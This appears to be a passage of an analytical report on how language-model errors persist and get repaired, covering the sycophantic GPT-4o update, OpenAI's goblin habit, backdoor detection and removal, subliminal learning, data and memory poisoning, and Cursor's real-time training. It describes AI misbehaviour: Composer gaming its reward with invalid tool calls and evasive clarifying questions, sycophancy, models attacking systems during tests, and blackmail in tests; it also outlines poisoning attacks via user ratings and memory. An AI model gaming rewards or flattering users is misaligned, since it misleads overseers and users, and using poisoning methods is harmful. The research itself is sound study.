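Researchers at Anthropic still differ in emphasis on how well such repairs generalize. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents developed training methods against ten faults, including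 deception and sycophancy, using about 30 minutes of training per attempt on a single processor. The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults, and the gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained for, to audits conducted through long conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

These findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks already measure, so their agents could try a method, check the score and try again. A developer with a vague report that a model "feels off" has no such score to test repairs against.

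### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

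The usual tests did not catch the problem. Scores on OpenAI's test sets looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model.

The rest happened quickly:

| Date in April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | The rollout begins |
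| Friday 25 | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI recognises the problem and changes the system instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 | A full rollback begins, which takes about 24 hours |

The faulty weights were in general use for about four days. The instruction reduced much of the harm within hours, and the rollback then took the weights out of service. This is the strongest recorded case against the fourth premise, because the repair took only days and needed no new training.

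The rollback depended on having a good earlier version and on the fault having arrived in a single update. Users also lost the update's improvements, such as fresher data. The older version may also have been sycophantic. OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time, and *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the company's plans to change training and system instructions further to steer the model away from sycophancy.

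### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, a habit that took the company months to trace. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked for the word "goblin" to be included in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

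The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation linked it to "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared outputs from training and found that the reward for a nerdy style favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

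The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when that personality wasn't in use. OpenAI thinks the habit spread because later training reused the model's own outputs, some of which mentioned the creatures. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a simple word filter would have flagged many harmless examples.

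OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after it first measured the habit. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never had the personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions.

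The instruction did not remove the habit from the weights. OpenAI published a command that lets users start Codex without the instruction if they want the creatures back. A patch was good enough here because mentioning goblins does little harm. It is more worrying that OpenAI took months to find the cause, even though the error showed up as a distinctive word that a computer can count and the company had access to the rewards, the training data and the usage figures.

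### Searching for backdoors nobody has reported

Goblins and flattery are visible to anyone who uses the model. A developer who worries about a backdoor has to go looking for it.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The defender can read the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. The defender also doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. Three methods that search for a trigger by following gradients never found the planted one, but did find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

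A much simpler method tries many candidate triggers and ranks them by attack success rate. It ranked the planted trigger first wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had added that trigger to the list of about 24,000 random tokens. The test therefore shows that a defender can recognise the trigger once it is on the list, which is easier than finding it. Extending the list also takes a lot of computation. With about 150 test prompts per candidate, 24,000 tokens require 3.6 million outputs, and all ordered pairs of those tokens would require 86 billion. Some of the benchmark's backdoors have no fixed trigger word and respond to the subject of the conversation.

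Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. However, they noticed that some poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak, which could alert a developer to a problem even if the trigger stays hidden. They trained most of their models on data that was 10% poisoned, so the effect might be weaker in an attack that uses less poison.

Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, relies on models memorising some of their training data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it tries to make the model reproduce poisoned examples, looks for text that recurs in them and ranks the possible triggers by their effects inside the model. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It works mainly for fixed triggers and comes with no guarantee.

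*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive way of writing about a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test covered only the sampling step, and Microsoft designed the scanner mainly for other kinds of trigger. The researchers also knew which subject to look for, an advantage that a real search would lack.

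Another approach is to catch the misbehaviour as it begins. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals reached an AUC above 0.99 on models with deliberately planted backdoors, without information about the trigger. However, bad outputs may be so rare that even a detector this accurate would raise far more false alarms than true ones. An attacker who knew about the detector could also train a backdoor to evade it.

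Detectors also depend on assumptions about how the attack works. *BackFlush* (2026), which promotes a rival method, argues that existing detectors mostly assume narrow, explicit triggers and do not work on misinformation. One detector looks for suspiciously high confidence. Another compares how the weights drift during further clean training, so it misses backdoors introduced after the initial stage.

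### From detection to removal

Finding a backdoor's trace inside a model does not necessarily show how to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features detected the trigger reliably, but turning them off rarely stopped the switch. Turning off other features, in the signal that passes from layer to layer, could stop it.

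Removal may also damage normal abilities. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten components most involved in processing such a trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. They found that the two sets shared three to six components (a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43), so deleting all ten trigger components could impair the model's ordinary use of languages. The overlap might also help defenders by narrowing where they need to look.

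A developer can sometimes train against a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Targeted latent adversarial training does this, though the developer still has to specify a bad behaviour to provoke. The developer disturbs the model's internal signals to provoke that behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. Ordinary safety training had not dependably removed backdoors, but this method improved backdoor removal in the models tested, according to the *Compositional Threat Analysis*.

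### Errors that nobody has found

The fourth premise is weaker than it sounds for known errors, which developers can often suppress within days. The weights may still contain the error, but most users will no longer encounter it. The premise is much stronger for unknown errors, because developers have to know what to fix before they can use any of these tools. They have to describe the problem in an instruction, choose a fact to edit, or list the documents to unlearn.

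An error can easily go unnoticed for longer than it takes to repair. In the earlier example of an error that causes 10,000 wrong outputs a day, the total is 50,000 if someone notices the error after three days and stops it two days later, but 1.2 million if nobody notices it before the next version.

Careful developers still miss serious problems. After its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe, and that it could not identify a single root cause in the training of Claude Mythos 5. It has since added tests for this behaviour, which will help with similar cases in future.

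Better tools for examining models could shorten the search. Anthropic has developed one that describes a model's internal signals in ordinary language. AI agents using it were better at finding out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved, without needing the training data that caused the misbehavior. But the agents had been told to investigate that model. Someone has to notice an accidental error before anyone can look for its cause, and nobody flagged the microscope phrase as nonsense until 2022.

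## Whether a new version removes the error

Whether a new version removes an error depends on how the developer makes that version and where its training data come from. Developers now release new models every few months, so an error could disappear with the next version even if nobody has noticed it. But the erroneous phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" was in GPT-3 and was still in GPT-4o four years later.

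### Three ways to make a new version

A developer can train a new version from scratch on repaired data, train it from scratch on the same data, or continue training from the old weights.

| New version | A flaw the developer knows about | A flaw nobody has found |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, repaired data | Disappears if the repair reaches all its sources | Usually returns, because its sources are still in the data |
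| From scratch, same data | Usually returns | Usually returns |
| Further training from the old weights | Disappears if the new training targets it well | Often stays, or fades slowly |

Training from scratch begins with random weights, so nothing carries over from the old model's weights. But a new model trained on the same sources will tend to repeat their falsehoods about as often as the old one did. Chance has more influence on some biases, such as the stereotypes that Yahia and colleagues found to vary widely between models with different random seeds, so a second run on the same data could weaken or strengthen such a bias.

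Training an existing model further costs less than training a new one from scratch, but the new version starts with the old one's flaw. New examples mostly change the behaviour they address, as they do in the stages of a single training run.

Frequent releases therefore don't guarantee short-lived errors. If each new version keeps an error with probability r, independently of the others, the error lasts on average for

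time between versions / (1 − r)

Let r be the probability that an error carries over from one version to the next. With a new version every two months and r = 0.9, an error lasts 20 months on average. With one new version a year and r = 0.5, it lasts 24 months, only slightly longer. These values of r are invented, and nobody has measured r for real errors.

### How errors reach the next version

An error passes most directly to a new version through reused datasets. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared four models' answers to questions about 300 writing systems and found that even different companies' models make similar mistakes. The correlations between pairs of models averaged 0.91 for false positives and 0.94 for false negatives. The paper attributes this to shared training material, although some features of writing systems may be hard for any model to judge. Two versions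 from the same company probably share even more training data.

Open models, which other developers can download and train further, often reuse base weights. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. But a shared base doesn't determine all of a model's behavior. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name, for example, a language or a dance. One DeepSeek V3 release gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of 96 categories, while the later V3.2 did so in 7. The paper attributes the change to training after the base model.

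Developers also train new models on text that earlier models wrote. OpenAI believes this helped spread the goblin habit, which it first measured in GPT-5.1 and still found in GPT-5.5. Earlier models can also label or choose the next model's training examples. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges tend to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, so their mistakes can become the new model's labels.

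Finally, people publish what models write, and developers collect web pages for the next training run.

### False claims that survive without endorsement

Published errors can also circulate without retraining, when one model reads another's articles. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated this with 12 facts, each paired with a false version that changed one detail. Four models, from the GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families, wrote short articles for a general audience over five rounds. Their source material always included six items with the false account and two with the correct one.

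From the third round on, Liu split the process into two branches. In one, the models also read the two articles from the previous round, and in the other, they read outside material of the same length instead. The experiment produced 768 articles, and the table shows the final round.

| Of 96 articles in each branch | With outside material | With recycled articles |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
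| Contained it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 |
| Endorsed it | 22 | 14 |
| Rejected it | 15 | 18 |
| Adopted the correct account | 25 | 22 |

Recycling made the false claim 7.3 percentage points more common, but the share of articles that endorsed it fell by 8.3 points. The models increasingly attributed the claim to other people. One article said that most community posts placed a NASA briefing in Houston. The briefing took place in Washington, so the article passed the error on to the next reader without endorsing it.

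The increase is small, and Kimi accounts for six of the seven additional articles. False material outnumbered correct material three to one in both branches, so the claims were common in both. When a second model judged the same articles, the rise was smaller (79 to 84) and the fall in endorsement slightly larger (19 to 9).

Liu also tried replacing the false detail in the recycled articles with a vague phrase, but this hardly helped. In one of two samples, 36 of 48 new articles repeated the error without rejecting it, with or without the replacement, because the outside material still contained the false detail.

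The models' weights stayed fixed, so the experiment tests what models do with text they read, not what they would learn from it in training. Still, it suggests a problem for data cleaning, because a filter that discarded only articles endorsing the falsehood would keep at least 60 of the 96 recycled-branch articles that repeat it without rejecting it. It is not known whether a model trained on those articles would state the falsehood as fact.

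### Bias in harmless-looking text

Filtering is even harder when the training text never mentions the flaw. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model could pass a social stereotype to another through stories and computer code. They weakened the safety training of a "teacher" model and had it write under the influence of a stereotype. They discarded every example their filters flagged as mentioning the stereotyped group, and fine-tuned "student" models on the rest.

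To measure the result, they used questions that the given information cannot settle, such as which of two people committed a crime. The right answer is always "unknown". If a student gives S stereotyped answers and A answers that go against the stereotype, its bias score is

100 × (S − A) / (S + A) × share of questions answered wrongly

Training on the stories raised the average score by 25.2 points for a Llama model, 19.5 for a Mistral model and 16.4 for an OLMo model. Training on the code raised it by 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5 points, respectively. Most of these figures come from whichever stage of training showed the largest increase, so the typical effect is smaller.

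Two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, checked about 30,200 of the training examples. Llama Guard 3 flagged 85 and Qwen3Guard flagged 425, none for the planted stereotype. Each example looked harmless on its own, so this was not really a failure of the guards.

Cho and colleagues also report that the students' scores on three general tests changed by at most 0.12 percentage points. This is hard to believe, because one of the reported changes, 0.03 points on a mathematics test with 1,319 questions, would be less than half a question. If the figures are really fractions rather than percentage points, some scores fell by around 10 points, which a developer would probably notice.

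A statistical check worked better than the guards. It measures whether the examples become more probable when a model is also given a statement of the stereotype, compared with neutral statements of the same form. The check flagged 15 of 24 contaminated datasets and none of 12 clean ones. But the developer has to suspect a particular stereotype and have access to the model that generated the data.

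The bias did not always pass from teacher to student. When an ordinary teacher wrote the data, the students' bias fell by 3 to 8 points on average. Training on mathematics problems, which leave little freedom in how to write the answer, raised it by at most 2.5 points. Data from a different model family usually had less effect than data from the same family. Mistral's average score rose by 19.3 points with data from a Mistral teacher and 6.6 with data from a Llama teacher, while OLMo's rose by 13.5 with its own family's data and fell by 2.7 with Llama's. There were exceptions, such as a stereotype about Muslims that passed strongly from Llama to both Mistral and a larger Qwen model.

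The result for ordinary teachers is reassuring about accidental bias, since a student trained on text from a reasonably well-behaved model may end up less biased. Stereotypes passed to students far more easily than their opposites. In free-form answers, the share that a judge rated as biased rose by 61.6 points after training for "poor people are lazy" and by 4.6 points after training for the reverse. The training data apparently strengthened a prejudice that the student already had from pretraining.

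### Subliminal learning and when it fails

Cho and colleagues built on subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In the original experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, a teacher model told to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers, and a student model trains on those numbers. The student sometimes answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal, although no cat appears in its training data.

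Cloud and colleagues explain this by the weights that teacher and student have in common at the start. In a simplified version of the argument, the teacher's weights then change by a small amount a. Let J be the matrix that records how the outputs on the training examples respond to each weight, so the teacher's outputs change by Ja. A student that takes one small step to match those outputs changes its weights by

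Δ = η Jᵀ J a

where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

a · Δ = η |Ja|²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any examples, even strings of numbers, therefore tends to pull the student's weights in the same direction as the teacher's. If the student starts from different weights, its matrix J is different too, and the overlap can be positive or negative.

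Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) tested how much a teacher and student model must share for subliminal learning to occur. They trained many small Pythia models on numbers generated by teachers with a favourite animal and compared them with control students whose teachers had none.

| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
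|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Without a shared starting point, the effect can still occur, but it nearly vanishes. It is this small even though the last column leaves out the students that failed to beat the controls. The models had only 160 million weights, but larger ones show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion weights wrote a million number sequences. A student from the same Qwen model then named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent.

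Useful abilities can pass the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen student on answers to general instructions from a model that was better at counting letters, and the student's letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points. The same answers made almost no difference to a Nemotron student, which scored 9.5% compared with 9.3% for its control.

Some traits do not transfer even between identical models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a trait transfers only if adding a fixed signal inside the model can bring it out. A fondness for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not meet this condition and did not transfer. One paper's title attributes trait transfer entirely to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all of a model's weights.

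In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote the training text and the teacher only supplied its probabilities for each next token, a common way to train a small model from a large one. The student still acquired the teacher's preference, and a few hundred texts used repeatedly had about 90% of the effect of 20,000 texts.

The choice of starting weights for a new version therefore matters as much as the choice of training text. A successor built on the old base weights is exposed to this kind of inheritance whenever it trains on its predecessor's outputs, while one that starts from new random weights is mostly protected against signals in numbers. The protection is weaker for ordinary prose. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between model families through natural language.

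### Whether outsiders can tell what two versions share

Someone who finds the same error in two versions would want to know whether both were trained on the same data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases with downloadable weights, from 17 families, against 24 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the developer names its public data sources. The 14 releases that gave substantial access to training data and code met 16.1 criteria on average, compared with 5.2 for the 27 that offered little beyond the weights.

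In 24 comparisons between one release and the next, the documentation score fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. Meta named Llama 1's data sources and gave the proportion of each, but its reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 contain no equivalent list. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. Only 3 of the 41 entries sufficiently described the mix of subjects in their data, and only 2 the mix of languages.

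A lower score doesn't prove that the data changed. Islam and Zaman gave credit for an older document only if the new release explicitly said it still applied, so a developer who reused a dataset without saying so would lose points. An old error is also most likely to return in that case. The family name doesn't show whether the data changed either, because two Llama versions could share most of their data or very little.

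The audit left out closed models such as GPT and Claude. For those, outsiders usually have to infer shared data from shared mistakes, as Snoswell and colleagues did with the microscope phrase.

### How long old versions stay in use

AI companies now release new versions very often. The earliest retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* appear to fall one year after each release. If so, Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026, six to ten weeks apart. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to endoflife.date, a community-run site that tracks software support dates. Pretraining alone can take months, so many of these versions probably build on earlier weights, though the companies rarely say whether they do.

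A new release doesn't remove the old one. The table combines dates from the two sites.

| Model | Released | Retired or due to retire | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 2026 | 3 years 7 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2027 | 2 years 8 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 2 years 1 month |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 1 year 4 months |
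| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 2 months |

GPT-4o, one of the models with the microscope phrase, is therefore still available to developers. The public chatbot often stops offering a model before developers lose access to it. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but other companies can build on it until April 2027.

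Guard models may change more slowly than the models they protect. OpenAI's text-moderation models, one of which Achara and Chhabra audited, were available from August 2022 to October 2025. Their replacement dates from September 2024 and is still the current version.

Part of the delay is deliberate. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days for public releases. Customers need the time because a replacement can break their software. They may also prefer to keep the old version. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found continuing demand for older Qwen and DeepSeek models after their successors appeared, and suggests that a version that has passed a company's tests is a safe choice even when a nominally stronger one exists.

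A model's errors can remain in published research after the model is retired. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) identified 20,575 papers that used closed models from major providers. By June 2026, 34.3% of them had used at least one model that no longer ran. Nobody can repeat those experiments on the original model to check whether its errors affected the results, and the papers can still be used as training data.

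Open-weight models have no enforceable end date. When Anthropic retires a model on its own service, requests to it fail. A developer that has published a model's weights can take down the download page, but it can't correct or switch off the copies on other people's computers, or the models others have derived from them. Each owner has to learn of the error and choose to replace or repair the model. Unlike users of a closed model, owners can do this without waiting for the original developer.

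### Errors that shrank

Some errors become less common from one version to the next. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which presents a system for finding a model's weaknesses, found that error rates in the Mistral family fell from 81% to 57%. The questions were chosen to expose errors, so these rates are far higher than in ordinary use. Some types of failure disappeared in newer models, while others persisted.

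Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some errors copied from the web, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. These are relatively easy to fix because experts have already identified them and written corrections. Anthropic likewise reduced blackmail in its tests after finding the behaviour and building a way to measure it. Larger datasets and models also help with random errors and rare facts, even when no one has reported the specific mistake.

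A new version can improve on average and still do worse on some tasks. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine small visual cues into a whole. The average recognition rate rose from 19.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 21.9% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. It rose by 37 and 34 percentage points on two types of image but fell by 33 and 13 on two others. These are limits of perception and may have nothing to do with flawed data, but a user who depended on a type that got worse would have been better off with the old version.

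*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) found a similar setback in three successive Llama models with 70 billion weights. The two older releases each matched the direction of human survey results on 13 of 14 test pairs, but the newest matched on only 10. The difference could be due to chance. Still, a company that had checked Llama 3.1 for simulating surveys would have to check Llama 3.3 separately. OpenAI and Anthropic both advise customers to test a replacement model on their own tasks before switching.

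## Whether a model should keep learning after release

If a model's weights kept changing while people used it, its errors could be corrected before the next version. But the model could also learn new errors the same way. The choice between freezing a model and letting it learn depends on how fast the developer wants it to change and whose feedback it would learn from.

### The case for each design

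The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative worries about models that learn in use, but it also explains why people want them. A coding assistant trained in January has no training data on a software library released in March, and it cannot learn a team's conventions. Users want a model that adapts to them, and businesses want one that improves from feedback. If thousands of people corrected the same mistake, a model that learned from them could get it right for everyone the next day.

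Learning after release already works well in some factories. In Feuerriegel's study of maintenance at Bosch, continual learning lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each product configuration. Retraining on the full history was impractical because the machines produce too much sensor data to keep. The setting was favourable, though, because the data came from the company's own machines and nobody had an obvious reason to falsify them, whereas a public chatbot would learn from strangers, some of whom might.

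The case for freezing is that a fixed model can be tested once, and the results stay valid for as long as it is in service. Researchers can repeat each other's experiments on it, and an auditor can examine the same weights that produced a harmful answer. Users can't retrain it by misleading it. Freezing also preserves what the model has learned, which further training can overwrite. The Oxford initiative points out that safety training sits in the same weights as everything else, so further training can also make a model stop refusing dangerous requests.

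### What kind of learning Tay involved

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which lasted about 16 hours on Twitter in March 2016, is the usual cautionary tale. Microsoft had built in filters, run user studies and stress-tested the chatbot before release. Tay's profile read "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets", according to the Eticas Foundation, and within a day it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". The company had expected Tay to improve by talking to more people, the technology site Neowin reported, and it admitted to a critical oversight about this particular attack.

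Microsoft did not say in these statements whether users had changed Tay's weights. Abuse of its "commenting skills" could also mean that Tay copied phrases from the current conversation or from a store of earlier messages, which a chatbot with frozen weights could also do. Tay is good evidence that hostile users can quickly find a weakness that a developer's tests missed, but much weaker evidence that updating weights is dangerous.

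### Cursor's five-hour updates

A better example of learning from users is Composer, Cursor's coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains it by reinforcement learning on real use. Developers normally train coding agents in simulated environments. A simulated computer can be very realistic, but the person who gives the agent instructions and judges its work is much harder to simulate, and training on real use removes the need to simulate either.

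Each cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current checkpoint and turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
2. The company calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and makes the changes.
3. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, it puts the new checkpoint into service.

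The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. The speed also makes training easier, because the company gets feedback on the same model, or nearly the same one, that it is about to adjust. Feedback on an older model would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh feedback is noisy, so the company needs large batches to make progress.

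Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. The improved model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor, which has an interest in presenting them well, gives no margins of error. The first two also measure users' reactions rather than whether the code is correct, so an edit with a hidden security flaw counts as a success if the user keeps it.

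Composer also learned to exploit its rewards, in one case through the tool calls it uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

The other exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer could not lose points for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are often useful, but the reward never discouraged them, and without a fix the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

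Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each exploit acts as a bug report. This is plausible for failures that users notice, such as an unfinished task. But in both cases, Cursor's staff had to find and fix the fault in the reward, because more training on the old reward would have strengthened the exploits.

Every checkpoint is a frozen model that Cursor tests before release. The five-hour cycle therefore shortens error lock-in without giving the model control over its own correction, because the company chooses the rewards, runs the tests and decides what to release. An error that users don't react to can still survive many updates. An error with a 0.999 probability of surviving each five-hour update would last 5,000 hours on average, or about seven months, by the earlier formula.

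### Users who teach a model falsehoods

Most of Cursor's users presumably want Composer to work, but *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines what a hostile user could do to a model whose developer periodically retrains it on users' ratings. The attacker could write prompts and rate the answers, but could not write the answers or alter the training data directly. The simulations used models with 7 billion weights and mixed the attacker's ratings with ordinary preference data.

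Hundreds of interactions were enough for the attack to change the retrained model's output for all users. Depending on the experiment, the output included invented facts, false financial news or insecure code, even in contexts that differed from the attack. The attack worked with two methods of preference training.

To find an upper limit, the researchers also gave the attacker direct access to the training data, which an ordinary user would not have. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in answer to 93% of open-ended questions. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so the test would not have revealed the attack.

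In these experiments the attacker supplied a tenth of the training data, far more than one person could contribute to a popular product. It is unclear whether this difference makes a real product safe. Hillel and colleagues note that Souly's team found the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share, but that result came from other kinds of training. Cursor's signals may be harder to fake than a thumbs-up, because an attacker would have to use the agent and keep its bad code.

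### Repeated misinformation during continued training

A developer can also keep a model up to date by continuing its pretraining on newly collected text, without ratings. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested whether false claims in such text can overwrite facts the model already knows. They paired well-established facts with plausible wrong answers, such as "tiger" for the fastest animal, and wrote each version in several styles, including news, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. They then continued training four Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion weights) on texts about 52 subjects.

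| Share of training texts with the false version | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which overstates the effect at 50%. Typically, another 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version. Excluding those, the false version made up roughly 7% to 14% of answers when a tenth of the texts were false, and 36% to 51% when half were. This is close to the earlier loss calculation's prediction that a model repeats an error about as often as its sources do.

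The models gave false answers in place of correct ones, while the share of unclear answers stayed about the same. The change tended to come suddenly, after long stretches in which the models' preferences were stable. When the training data contained only false texts, the change became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps, so a developer who tested the model before then might have concluded that the new data were harmless. Surprisingly, answers about common and concrete facts shifted more than answers about specialised ones.

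Churina and colleagues partly reversed the damage by copying internal signals from the clean model into the poisoned one, which restored up to 56.8% of the correct preferences. The method worked less well the more strongly a model preferred the false answer. It is also a laboratory technique that requires a clean copy of the model.

The paper describes the false claims as overwriting facts without lowering overall performance, but its other results don't fully support this. Scores on a commonsense test fell sharply, and late in training the models' explanations of their false answers broke down into fragments and loops. A developer would probably notice that. But scores on tests of truthfulness and alignment mostly held steady, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

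The training texts covered only the tested facts, which makes this a harsh test. A real stream of new text would contain far more material on other subjects, although false claims could still outnumber true ones on any one subject. Well-documented corrections should also gradually replace a falsehood from pretraining through the same process, but the experiment did not test this.

### Poisoned memory with fixed weights

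Freezing the weights prevents both of these problems until the next version, but it does not protect a product with long-term memory. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) describes attacks that place false or malicious items in an assistant's memory. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia told O'Flaherty that, unlike a prompt injection, a planted memory may affect the assistant weeks later, in a conversation unrelated to the attacker.

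Suppose an AI office assistant reads a document with false bank details for a supplier and saves them. A month later, an employee asks it to prepare a payment, and the assistant uses the saved details. The money could go to the wrong account even if the model's weights contain no relevant error.

A poisoned memory is easier to repair than poisoned weights, because the repair only requires deleting the bad entry. The damage also usually stays within one account, or within one company if its employees share a memory. But someone has to find the entry first, and deleting it does not reverse a payment already made.

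### Repairing errors and absorbing new ones

Any mechanism that lets feedback correct a model quickly can also let bad feedback introduce errors quickly. The table compares four designs on both counts.

| Design | Time to repair an error | Time to absorb a new error from use | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, new version every few months | Months in the weights; hours or days for an outside patch | None before the next version | Everyone |
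| Frozen model with memory | Minutes | Minutes | Usually one account |
| New checkpoint every five hours | Hours, if feedback reveals the error | Hours | Everyone |
| Weights that change during each conversation | Possibly minutes | Possibly minutes | One user or everyone, depending on the design |

A small example shows when speed helps. Let p be the probability that a model answers some question wrongly, and let w be the share of positive feedback that goes to the wrong answer. Suppose each update closes a tenth of the gap between them:

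new p = p + 0.1 × (w − p)

The model starts out wrong 30% of the time, and 5% of honest users' approvals go to the wrong answer. An attacker targets two questions. For each, the attacker adds 10 approvals of the wrong answer to every batch of feedback, or about 330 in a week with an update every five hours. The popular question gets 1,000 honest approvals per batch, so w, the wrong answer's share of all approvals, is about 6%. The obscure question gets 5, so w is about 68%.

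| After one week | Popular question: wrong answers | Obscure question: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 30% | 30% |
| One weekly update | 28% | 34% |
| An update every five hours | 7% | 67% |

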